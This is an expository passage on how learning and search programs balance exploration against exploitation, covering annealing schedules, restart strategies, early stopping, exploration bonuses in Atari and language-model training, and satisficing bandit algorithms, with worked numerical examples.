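With a trap of depth 1 and $c = 1$, this chance is $1/(1+t)$. The chances add up to infinity, so the program will get out of the trap however often it falls in. With $c = 0.5$, the chance is $1/(1+t)^2$ and the sum is finite, so the program may fall into the trap and never get out. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain Hajek's theorem similarly, as requiring that infinitely many attempts to escape the deepest trap succeed.

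Such a schedule is extremely slow. If the deepest trap has a depth of 5, then $c$ must be at least 5, and the temperature takes about 485 million steps to fall to 0.25. In practice, programs more often multiply the temperature by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99, it falls from 5 to 0.25 in about 300 steps, which is far too fast to meet Hajek's condition. A program that started at temperature 1 and attempted a rise of 1 at every step would accept about 22 of them in all, and by step 300 its chance of accepting another would be around one in a billion. Programmers usually don't know the depth of the deepest trap either, so they couldn't choose $c$ correctly even if they had time to run the slower schedule.

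Breaking Hajek's condition may do very little harm in practice. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that a sensible program remembers the best solution it has visited, so it only needs to visit a best solution at some point, not finish on one. For very long runs, the mathematical guarantee of having done so is better for a pure random walk, which ignores how good each solution is, than for slow cooling. They conclude that such guarantees are largely irrelevant, because they involve constants that are often larger than the number of possible solutions. The same analysis can't show that annealing beats checking every solution in turn. Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, likewise report that practitioners consider the schedules with a guarantee too slow and usually prefer others.

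The case for annealing therefore rests mostly on experiments, and their results are mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarise a large set of tests by Johnson and colleagues, who repeatedly lowered the temperature by a fixed factor. In dividing a network into two parts with few links between them, annealing beat the strongest traditional methods by at most about 5% given equal computing time. In finding routes through cities, it beat repeated runs of simple improvement methods but consistently lost to a specialised algorithm by Lin and Kernighan.

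The temperature may not need to fall. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis found no convincing theoretical argument for a falling temperature over a constant one, although the choice of schedule changed the quality of the solutions by as much as 10% in one comparison. Cohn and Fielding later gave examples where a fixed temperature is justified in both theory and practice. At a fixed temperature, the program keeps accepting worse solutions however good the current one is, so someone has to decide when to stop it.

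### Schedules that react to results

A programmer can also tie exploration to what the agent experiences. The result depends a lot on which quantity the schedule follows.

Tokic proposed in 2010 that $\varepsilon$ should depend on how much the agent's value estimates are changing. Each situation has its own $\varepsilon$, which the program raises after a large change in the estimate and gradually lowers after small ones. The agent therefore explores while results still differ substantially from its estimates and becomes greedy once the estimates have settled.

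Estimates can settle at any level of performance. An agent that has always chosen the 50% arm may have a very stable and accurate estimate of 50%, and its $\varepsilon$ will fall just as it would on the 80% arm. It stops exploring because its estimate has stopped changing, and a target of 65% would have no effect. If the arm it is using got worse, the estimate would change and exploration would increase again, which would not happen under a schedule based only on time. An improvement in a neglected arm would not have this effect.

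Such a schedule also depends on how the agent averages its results. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result, even a correct estimate of 80% will rise by 2 percentage points after every success and fall by 8 after every failure. The estimate never settles completely, so $\varepsilon$ never reaches zero. If the agent instead takes an ordinary average of all past results, the thousandth result moves the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and exploration fades.

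A more direct method ties $\varepsilon$ to reward. In *RBED* (2019), short for reward-based epsilon decay, the program starts with a low reward threshold. Each time the agent's latest reward reaches the threshold, the program lowers $\varepsilon$ and raises the threshold; otherwise, both stay the same. The aim is to let the agent exploit more only after it has shown that it has learned something. Fast and slow learners would then have a similar $\varepsilon$ at the same level of performance.

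For example, suppose the goal in a game is 100 points. The threshold starts at 1 point and $\varepsilon$ starts at 1. Each time the agent reaches the threshold, the threshold rises by 1 and $\varepsilon$ falls by 0.01. An agent that levels off at 70 points will keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.30 indefinitely, whereas a time-based schedule would have kept reducing its exploration and left it at 70 points. An agent that reaches 100 points stops exploring because it has met the target.

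This rule uses only one reward, so a lucky result can lower $\varepsilon$. An agent that averages 70 points but occasionally scores 90 will eventually pass every threshold up to 90, and $\varepsilon$ will fall to 0.10 even if the agent's play hasn't improved. Because $\varepsilon$ can only decrease, exploration doesn't increase again if rewards later drop.

Averaging the rewards would reduce the influence of luck, but exploration itself lowers the average. Suppose an agent has identified the 80% arm and has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3. It succeeds $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.67$, or 76%, of the time. If the next threshold is 78%, the agent will pass only by luck, even though its greedy choice is already good enough, and $\varepsilon$ will stay at 0.3 until it does. A program can avoid this by testing the agent with exploration switched off and comparing that score with the threshold.

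Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the agent to maximise reward plus a bonus for policy entropy. Policy entropy measures how spread out the agent's choices are, and a weight $\alpha$, also called the temperature, scales the bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues designed the algorithm mainly for continuous actions such as the movements of a robot's joints, but the three arms are enough to show the effect. With this bonus, the best policy chooses each arm with probability proportional to $\exp(\mu_a/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, it picks the 80% arm 70.5% of the time, the 70% arm 26% of the time and the 50% arm 3.5% of the time. The entropy of this policy is 0.71.

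If each success is worth two points instead of one, the same $\alpha$ makes the agent much greedier. It picks the best arm 88% of the time, and its entropy falls to 0.38. To avoid retuning $\alpha$ for every task, Haarnoja and colleagues automated the adjustment. The programmer sets a target entropy, and the program raises $\alpha$ when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. For a target of 0.71, the program would double $\alpha$ to 0.2, and the agent would return to its earlier mix of choices.

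This control keeps the agent's randomness near a set level. The entropy target is formally a minimum, but maximizing reward normally brings entropy down close to it. Even when the agent on the three arms knows every arm's success rate exactly, it keeps choosing worse arms 29.5% of the time, which loses it an average of 0.036 successes per choice. These random choices don't stop when the agent does well or increase when it does badly. They do keep its behaviour varied, which can help if the task changes.

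### Restarting and the value of several attempts

Random restarts deal with traps by leaving them behind altogether. Suppose a program always moves to a better neighbouring solution and stops when there is none. Where it ends up depends on where it starts. If a single run finds the best region with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs finds it is

$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

This reaches 90% with 22 runs and 99% with 44. The program keeps the best result of all runs, so further restarts take more time but never make the outcome worse.

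A program with a fixed plan of 22 runs does not adjust to how well it is doing. If the first run finds the best region, the program still makes the other 21, which are necessary unless it can tell that the first result was the best. If a programmer sets a target score and ends the search at the first run that reaches it, the program needs 10 runs on average instead of 22, assuming that only the best region meets the target. Restarting is then satisficing in Simon's sense, with each complete run corresponding to an offer for the house.

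However, a restart also throws away everything the last run got right. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example by Hajek in which a problem consists of many identical, independent parts. If there are 20 parts and each run has a 50% chance of getting each one right, only about one run in a million gets all 20 right. In Hajek's example, annealing at a well-chosen temperature does much better than repeated restarts because it can correct one wrong part while leaving most of the others alone. Other methods fall between continuing and restarting, such as returning to a promising state from an archive or rolling back a language model's training to an earlier version.

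### How long to let each run go on

Some programs may never finish a given run. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, give the example of a program that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. A supervising program that stops each run after one second and starts a new one succeeds after 100 seconds on average.

More generally, let $X$ be the random time that a run needs to succeed. If every run is stopped after a time limit $t$, the expected total time is

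$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le t] + \frac{P(X>t)}{P(X\le t)}\,t.$$

The first term is the length of the successful run, and the second is the expected number of failed runs times the length of each. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that if the distribution of $X$ is known, the best strategy is to use the same limit for every run. This is because a failed run adds no information about the distribution, so the problem after each failure is the same as it was at the start.

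Restarting doesn't always help. Ashur and Har-Peled note that if $X$ is equally likely to take any value between two bounds, the best limit is the upper bound, which means never restarting. The same choice between continuing and restarting arises when a budget allows either one long run of an agent or two short ones.

Usually nobody knows the distribution, and doubling the limit after each failure can work very badly. In the example above, runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on give an infinite expected total time, because longer runs are no more likely to succeed than short ones. By the tenth failure the program has spent 1,023 seconds, and its next run still has only a 1% chance of success.

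Luby and colleagues found a sequence of limits that avoids this:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

The program extends the sequence by repeating everything so far once and then adding the next power of two. The first 15 runs consist of eight 1-second runs, four 2-second runs, two 4-second runs and one 8-second run. Each length gets 8 seconds in total, so the program divides its time equally among them. If the best limit is 4 seconds, a quarter of the first 32 seconds goes to runs of that length. The program adds new lengths more and more slowly, because each is twice the last.

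This is why the Luby sequence takes an expected time of at most a constant times $L \log L$, where $L$ is the expected time of the best strategy for someone who knows the distribution. Luby and colleagues also proved that no strategy can improve on this order of growth without knowing the distribution. For the program that finishes after one second or never, the sequence takes about 315 seconds on average, compared with 100 for someone who knows to restart every second.

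Ashur and Har-Peled found simpler strategies that are equally good. In one, the program picks a random whole number $t$ with probability $6/(\pi^2 t^2)$, runs for $t$ seconds, and repeats with a new $t$ until a run succeeds. About 61% of the runs last one second, 15% last two, and very long runs are rare but possible. With high probability, a sequence of limits drawn this way gives an expected time of the same order as the Luby sequence. In another strategy, the program suspends runs that reach their limit and resumes them later, when a longer run is due.

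None of these limits depends on how promising a run looks. The only result that matters is success, which ends the search. This suits problems where a program can check an answer. Ashur and Har-Peled mention solvers that look for an assignment satisfying a list of logical conditions, and once a solver finds one, there is no better one to find.

Finding the shortest route through 1,000 cities is different because the program normally can't check whether it has succeeded. Each run of an improvement method ends with a route whose length the program can measure, but a shorter one may exist. The guarantee for the Luby sequence applies only if someone first defines success, for example as any route under 20,000 km. It then limits the expected time to find such a route, but doesn't cover the search for anything shorter.

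### Abandoning a run because of how it is going

A supervising program that uses intermediate results can do better than one with a fixed limit. Streeter (2019), in *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization*, worked out the best way to use these results. His main example is a search for good settings for training an image classifier, such as the size of the correction made after each batch of examples. The program picks settings at random, trains the classifier for a while, and then either continues or tries new settings, depending on the classifier's accuracy so far. The search succeeds when the classifier reaches a target accuracy fixed in advance.

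Consider a rule for when to give up on a run. Let $q$ be the probability that a run under this rule succeeds and $c$ its expected cost. If the program applies the rule again and again to fresh runs, the expected total cost $K$ satisfies

$$K = c + (1-q)K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{c}{q}.$$

The best rule therefore has the highest probability of success per unit of cost, $q/c$. Streeter proved that no other strategy has a lower expected cost, even one that can switch back and forth between unfinished runs.

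Suppose a full run takes 100 units of computation and reaches the target 10% of the time. Running every attempt to the end then takes 1,000 units on average to reach the target. Now suppose the program stops every run that is below the median after 20 units. Half the runs take 20 units and half take 100, for an average of 60. If this rule stops one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded, the probability of success $q$ falls to 0.09, but the expected total still drops to about 667 units.

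The optimal rule stops a run once continuing offers a lower chance of success per unit of computation than starting again. Streeter stresses that this can happen before the run is almost certain to fail. The rule can therefore abandon a run that is doing fairly well but has stopped improving, and it never goes back to a run it has abandoned. Streeter showed that this is the Gittins index strategy for a bandit problem with an unlimited supply of identical arms, where a fresh arm is always as good as any arm was at the start.

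He tested the idea on recorded training runs from 720 random settings for a small classifier called LeNet and 128 for a larger one called Inception-v3. For some target accuracies, rules based on how each run compared with the others reached the target up to 13 times faster than random search on LeNet and up to 5 times faster on Inception-v3. A well-chosen fixed time limit helped much less, saving about half the time at a demanding target on LeNet. A limit that was too short could make the expected time infinite, because no run would last long enough to reach the target.

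These gains require good knowledge of how training runs usually develop. Streeter learned his rules from some recorded runs and tested them on others of the same kind, but someone with a new problem has no such records. He also tried a version that started without records and spent half its time collecting them by random search. It was competitive with Hyperband, an existing method that tries many settings briefly and continues the most promising, but it remained far from the best possible result. Hyperband did best on LeNet and was significantly worse than random search on Inception-v3.

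Streeter's method still depends heavily on the target, which determines which runs are worth continuing and when the search ends. Someone who raises the target afterwards will probably need a different rule, because a run with a good chance of reaching 90% accuracy may have almost no chance of reaching 95%. If no settings can reach the new target, $q$ is zero for every rule and the program restarts forever.

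A researcher who wants the best classifier has no such target. If she knows the distribution of final accuracies and can put a price on each run, she can use the reservation value from the Pandora's box problem to decide when another full run is no longer worth its cost. Most people know neither, so they fix the number of runs or hours in advance and keep the best result. The program then restarts as many times after an excellent first run as after a poor one.

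## Do exploration bonuses disappear once rewards are good?

An exploration bonus is extra value credited to an action because it is uncertain or unfamiliar. It steers the agent towards particular options it knows little about, whereas annealing and random restarts make a program explore by chance. Most bonuses shrink as the agent becomes familiar with an option, regardless of how much reward it is getting. They can therefore run out while the agent is still doing badly, and many may remain after it has met its target.

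### A bonus for rarely tried arms

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced a rule for bandit problems called UCB1, short for upper confidence bound. The agent tries each arm once and from then on chooses the arm with the highest score:

$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of choices. The square root is the bonus. It is large for an arm the agent has rarely tried, because that arm's true average could be much higher than $\bar{x}_a$.

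Suppose the target is 65%. The agent has tried the 70% arm 1,000 times with an average of 0.7, and the 80% arm 20 times with an unlucky average of 0.6. (The 50% arm is left out to keep the example short.)

| Arm | Tries | Average so far | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.43 |

The agent tries the 80% arm next, although the other arm, which it has tried more often, already meets the target. If the 80% arm's average stayed at 0.6, its score would fall below the other arm's only after almost 300 tries in total. More probably, its average will rise towards 0.8 during those tries and the agent will keep choosing it.

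The formula doesn't include a target reward. The absolute level of reward doesn't affect the agent's choice either, because adding 0.1 to every average would raise all the scores equally. The agent explores less when one arm is clearly better than the others, whether or not that arm's reward is satisfactory.

UCB1 also never permanently stops trying an arm. As *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) points out, an arm's bonus gradually increases while the agent isn't choosing it, since $\ln t$ grows and $N_a$ does not. This increase leads the agent to keep trying each arm, at the slowly growing number of tries that the Lai-Robbins bound requires.

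Auer and colleagues proved a logarithmic upper bound on UCB1's regret that holds after any number of choices, for any rewards between 0 and 1. For the full three-arm example, the bound is 984 lost successes in 10,000 choices, only slightly fewer than the 1,000 lost by an agent that always chooses the 70% arm. UCB1 should lose far fewer than the bound allows. A rough calculation that assumes every average is accurate gives about 134 lost successes in the first 10,000 choices and 33 in the next 10,000. Epsilon-greedy choice with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.1 would keep losing 133 in every 10,000.

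A schedule that depends only on time can match this, but the programmer has to know more about the problem. Auer and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for epsilon-greedy choice when $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, if the programmer knows a lower limit on the gap between the two best arms. In their simulations of 100,000 choices, the schedule almost always did best when it was well tuned, but its performance quickly got worse when it wasn't. A modified UCB1 came close to the well-tuned schedule in most cases without tuning for each problem.

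### Counting visits and predicting outcomes

In a video game, an agent moves through a huge number of situations, or states, and may need hundreds of correct actions before it scores a point. An agent that acts at random rarely scores. Programmers therefore add an exploration bonus $i_t$ to the game's reward $e_t$ and train the agent on the sum $e_t + \beta i_t$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus.

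The simplest bonus is based on the number of times the agent has visited a state. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes two common versions, $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is that number. With the second version, the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first.

Because this bonus has no $\ln t$ term, an arm's bonus doesn't grow while the agent is trying other arms. Suppose an agent chose between the 70% and 80% arms by adding $0.5/\sqrt{N}$ to each average. If the 80% arm had only 15 successes in its first 25 tries, its score would be $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$. The score of the 70% arm would stay slightly above 0.7 however often the agent tried it, so the agent would never go back to the better arm. An 80% arm has 15 or fewer successes in its first 25 tries about 1.7% of the time.

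Simple counts don't work in most video games, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2016, the pseudo-count. A program learns to estimate how probable each screen is and checks how much its estimate for a screen rises after seeing that screen once more. If the estimate rises from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the pseudo-count is approximately

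$$\hat{N} = \frac{1}{\rho'/\rho - 1}.$$

If the model's probability for a screen rises from 1% to 1.1% after it trains on that screen once, the pseudo-count is about 10 and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. If the probability rises to 1.01% instead, the pseudo-count is about 100 and the bonus is about 0.1. Screens that resemble familiar ones get a high count even if the agent has never seen them.

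Other bonuses use prediction errors. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module. The program learns to describe each state by a short list of numbers, or features, by using the features before and after an action to guess which action the agent took. This favours features that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the chosen action. The bonus is the squared error of this prediction, and it shrinks as the network learns what the agent's actions do.

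Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, doesn't predict the future at all. One neural network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat{f}(s_t) - f(s_t) \rVert^2.$$

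The numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful because the second network copies them well only for screens like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the second network on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

How fast the bonus fades therefore depends on how much the second network has trained. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of a game in parallel, they trained this network on only a sample of the extra data so that the bonus would shrink at the same rate as before. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) treats the fading as a serious drawback, because the network eventually copies the numbers well enough for the bonus to disappear, which can happen before the agent has scored anything.

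### Why noise can keep a bonus high

A prediction error can also stay high forever. Suppose a program has to predict fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. Its best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however many tosses it has seen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the thought experiment of an agent that stays in front of a television showing static because it can never predict the next image.

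For example, if a flickering light next to the 70% arm earned a constant bonus of 0.15, that arm would be worth 0.85 to the agent and the 80% arm only 0.80. The agent would choose the worse arm forever, even if it knew both success rates exactly. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that a persistent bonus changes the problem the agent is solving and may bias its final behaviour.

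Burda and colleagues saw this happen in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids hazards in a series of rooms. They replaced their own prediction problem with predicting the next screen and kept everything else the same. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points on average. An agent without a bonus scored 2,497, and one with random network distillation scored 8,152.

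Random network distillation avoids this trap because the current screen completely determines the numbers the second network has to copy. But if the screens keep changing at random, new ones will always appear, and the bonus may take a very long time to fade.

Even without such noise, a bonus can keep shaping behaviour after an agent has collected all the rewards it reliably can. Burda and colleagues noticed that agents trained with random network distillation often reached this point and then kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggested that the bonus for these moments stayed high because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent had rarely experienced them. They observed this by watching the agents and did not measure how often it happened.

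Such behaviour is exploration only if it can reveal something useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which a bonus leads the agent away from the only informative action. A machine has a display and an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts up, the agent can inspect it to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off the display. Otherwise the display stays on and shows random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. If the alarm rings, the agent hears it whether or not it inspected the machine.

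The agent loses nothing of value by inspecting the machine, because it could generate equally good random digits itself. If it doesn't inspect, it can't be sure that the alarm won't ring, however long it waits. Yet Viteri and colleagues proved that with their count-based bonus, every strategy that maximises the total over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. The same is true of two bonuses for hard-to-predict observations, at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

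Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs works better. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, a strategy that explores strictly better by the paper's criterion always gains more information in total, without discounting. These results concern the best strategies for each bonus, which an agent may not learn in practice. But they do show that a high bonus is poor evidence that an agent is still finding things out.

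### Getting back to promising places

A bonus that fades too early causes a different problem. An agent that starts between two long corridors might explore half of the left one, using up the bonuses along the way, then happen to turn right and explore all of the right one. The unexplored half of the left corridor still offers a high bonus, but the agent has little incentive to return because it would have to cross familiar ground that offers almost none.

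An agent that planned perfectly would still cross familiar areas to reach a bonus beyond them, since a bonus 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99. But an agent that learns from recent experience may no longer have an accurate estimate of what lies beyond the familiar areas. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem detachment, which they define as losing track of interesting areas to explore from. They suspected that it had affected many earlier algorithms, including those with bonuses for new states.

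They described a second problem, derailment, in which an agent knows the way to a promising place but its random actions stop it from getting there. If the route takes 100 precise steps and 5% of the agent's actions are random, it has a 0.6% chance of making no random moves on the way. If 1% are random, the chance is 37%. An annealing schedule, which gradually reduces the randomness, can therefore keep the agent from reaching a distant place until late in training, when it also explores little after it arrives.

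The algorithm *Go-Explore* (2019) keeps an archive of the states it has visited and how to reach them. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new states to the archive. A state therefore remains available as a starting point even after it is no longer novel. The search continues until it finds a solution, and a later phase makes that solution robust to random variation in the game. According to *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021), Go-Explore outperformed all earlier methods on Atari games.

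*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) kept the bonus but changed how it fades. Its agent, also called Never Give Up, multiplies two measures of novelty. The first compares the current state with a memory of earlier states in the same episode (one attempt at the game). The agent clears this memory at the start of each episode, so a state it has visited thousands of times can earn the same bonus as before. The second measure uses random network distillation and fades over the whole of training. It can multiply the bonus by up to 5 for unusually unfamiliar states but never reduces it below the first measure.

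Some of the bonus therefore remains however well the agent plays. To keep this from harming the final result, the program trains a family of policies with different weights on the bonus, including one with a weight of zero. All of them share one neural network, so the zero-weight policy, which is trained only to increase the score, can learn from what the others discover. The program uses this policy when exploration is no longer wanted.

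Never Give Up had a median score of 1,344% across 57 Atari games, where 100% is a standard human benchmark. It was the first agent to score above zero in *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or hand-designed features, averaging 8,400 points. However, it always gave each policy in the family the same share of training, whether or not that policy was helping. In *Surround*, it played about as badly as a random policy, although the agent it was built on got the best possible score.

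The successor, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues' *Agent57* (2020), made the choice of policy depend on game scores. It has 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight and discount factor, and treats the choice among them as a bandit problem. At the start of each episode, the program uses a version of UCB1 to pick a policy based on scores from the last 160 episodes. These scores exclude the exploration bonuses, so the program picks policies with larger bonus weights less often if they score worse than the others. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

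Success can therefore reduce exploration in Agent57, but no score ends it. The program compares policies with one another and does not use the human benchmark. During training, it also picks a policy at random half the time, so each of the 32 policies gets at least about 1.6% of the episodes on average, even after the agent has mastered the game.

### When ordinary reward is enough

Results on the hardest games are weak evidence of whether a bonus helps an agent that could do well without one. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested this by adding different bonuses to the same learning program, Rainbow, and training each version on 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then used the same settings on other Atari games.

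Exploration bonuses helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where pseudo-counts did best, reaching 5,000 points. On most other games known for hard exploration, bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy exploration. On a small set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than epsilon-greedy on every game except *Seaquest*. Random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module only matched epsilon-greedy.

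Ali Taïga and colleagues concluded that bonuses are generally harmful when exploration is easy. In the results they describe, though, the clear harm came from pseudo-counts, and the other two bonuses mostly didn't help. A bonus weight chosen on one very hard game may also have been too high for easy ones. An easy game also differs somewhat from one the agent has already learned to play well, where a bonus that once helped may have become a distraction.

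The best weight may therefore change during training, and Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed a way to adjust it automatically. Their method, EIPO, trains two policies side by side. One pursues only the task reward, and the other pursues

$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{bonus}}.$$

The program estimates how much task reward each policy earns. If the curious policy earns less than the other, the program raises $\alpha$, which reduces the bonus's relative weight. If the curious policy earns more, the program lowers $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the two rewards have equal weight, and at $\alpha = 3$ the task reward counts four times as much as the bonus.

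The first test used a small grid world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appeared in new places along the corridor in every episode, so random network distillation kept giving a bonus there. An agent with a fixed bonus weight spent its time in the corridor and did worse than one with no bonus. With EIPO, $\alpha$ fell until the agent started to find the goal and later rose as it collected more reward.

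The researchers then compared the methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one method would score higher than another. Random network distillation with a fixed weight had a 49% chance of beating an agent without a bonus, so on average it made no difference. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent without a bonus and a 59% chance of beating a version that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule. The second result suggests that adjusting the bonus in response to results works better than reducing it on a schedule. EIPO's advantage was less consistent when combined with the intrinsic curiosity module, and the researchers could not tell whether the bonus or their settings caused this.

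EIPO has no measure of when the agent is getting enough guidance from the environment, although MIT News' *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* describes the algorithm as suppressing curiosity at that point. If both policies earn the same task reward, the rule leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, whether that reward is high or low. The program only estimates the difference, so $\alpha$ may drift anyway. In some games, $\alpha$ fell during training. In *Carnival*, it fell near the end as the score suddenly jumped. A rule that turned off curiosity at a satisfactory score could have prevented that improvement.

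### Bonuses for language models

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to training language models, where what should count as new is less obvious. Two answers can express the same idea in different words, so counting exact answers would make almost everything seem new. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise some novelty scores just by producing incoherent text.

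One option is to compare the model's internal states. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) takes a bonus that is standard in simpler bandit problems and applies it to a representation drawn from those states. The bonus would be equivalent to counting visits if every answer were either identical or completely unrelated to each earlier one. The method doesn't need the extra networks that random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module use. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other work that uses random network distillation, UCB1-style bonuses, or rewards for policy entropy.

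Giving a bonus for every step can also reward longer answers. *Count Counts* (2025) adds up the squared uncertainty of each step and takes the square root of the total. An answer with 100 equally uncertain steps then gets 10 times the bonus of a single step, instead of 100 times. The method also filters the bonuses, because frequent bonuses could encourage aimless exploration.

The biggest change is that some of these bonuses depend directly on success. In *CDE* (2025), the bonus is larger for answers the model was less likely to give, but it is capped at a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. If that fraction is a quarter, an answer with a reward of 1 can earn at most another 0.25. An answer with a reward of 0 gets no bonus, however unusual it is. The cap stops the model from favoring unusual answers over correct ones.

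*ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only among correct answers. The program keeps a record of earlier answers to each question and gives a correct answer a bonus for differing from them. It adds this bonus after comparing the ordinary rewards of several attempts at the same question. This matters most when every attempt is correct, because the comparison then favours none of them. The bonus still favours unusual correct methods, so training continues to encourage varied answers after the model has solved the question. The bonus for a particular method fades as similar answers accumulate in the record.

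Success therefore turns this bonus on, whereas an agent that settles for doing well enough would stop exploring at that point. But the new method only has to be correct and different from the old one. It may be no better, and the program doesn't look for the best method among them.

Most of this work rewards answers to questions, and there is less evidence on agents that act over several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a small test with agents that search a collection of documents. In one version, the agent earned 1 point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. Another version added a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the current training batch had retrieved. This bonus didn't have to fade as the documents became familiar, because the program compared attempts only within a batch and an agent could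 earn the bonus again later for the same documents. The agent could also earn it with a wrong answer.

The agent's capabilities improved more without the bonus. The researchers suggested that the bonus had little room to help because the model was already producing 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem before this training. But a memory conflict on a shared computer stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, so the two versions did not get equal training.

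## How does a learner explore when it has a target to reach?

Most exploration schedules and bonuses don't depend on whether the agent is already doing well enough. Some bandit algorithms include a performance target in the objective, so the agent has no reason to explore further once it has found an arm that meets the target. The difficulty is determining when an arm meets it.

### How sure the agent has to be

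Reverdy and colleagues give the agent a target and a chance of error it will tolerate, $\delta$. An arm is acceptable once the agent assigns a probability above $1-\delta$ to the arm's average reward being at or above the target.

Suppose the target is 65% and $\delta$ is 5%. If the results match the true success rates, the agent needs roughly 20 tries to accept the 80% arm and 230 to accept the 70% arm. With $\delta$ at 1%, it needs about twice as many tries. With $\delta$ at zero, no number of tries is enough, because a 50% arm could produce any finite series of results by luck. Reverdy and colleagues conclude that an agent settles after a finite time if it accepts a small chance of error, but never stops exploring if it requires certainty.

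Part of this difference arises because their measure of mistakes, satisficing regret, ignores any shortfall once the agent is confident enough that an arm meets the target. An agent that is wrongly confident in the 50% arm can choose it forever without penalty, even though it falls an average of 15 successes short of the target in every 100 choices.

Reverdy and colleagues also claimed that if $\delta$ is zero, satisficing regret must grow at least logarithmically, as ordinary regret does. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, showed that this is wrong. The proof relied on a theorem about an agent that picks several arms at once and so has to identify all the best ones, but an agent with a target needs only one good arm. It doesn't need to be certain about that arm, because it can keep using it and watch the results, which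 adds no satisficing regret as long as the arm is good enough.

### Settling without certainty

Michel and colleagues' simplest algorithm tries each arm once. After that, if any arm's average so far is at or above the target, it chooses the arm with the highest average. Otherwise it picks an arm at random.

With a target of 65%, this agent can choose the 50% arm for two reasons. First, the arm's average may be above the target by luck. This becomes less likely as the agent tries the arm more. The chance is about one in six after 10 tries and less than one in 500 after 100, and the sum of these chances over all future tries is finite. Second, the agent may pick the 50% arm at random because every average is below the target. It is then equally likely to pick the 80% arm, whose average will eventually rise above 65% and stay there, so the random picks will stop.

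For the three arms, Michel and colleagues' formula shows that the expected satisficing regret is at most about 27 successes, however many choices the agent makes. A sharper inequality for rewards of 0 or 1 lowers this limit to about 7. UCB1, which has no target, keeps returning to the 50% arm. By a rough calculation, its satisficing regret is 23 after 10,000 choices and 35 after 100,000, and it keeps growing.

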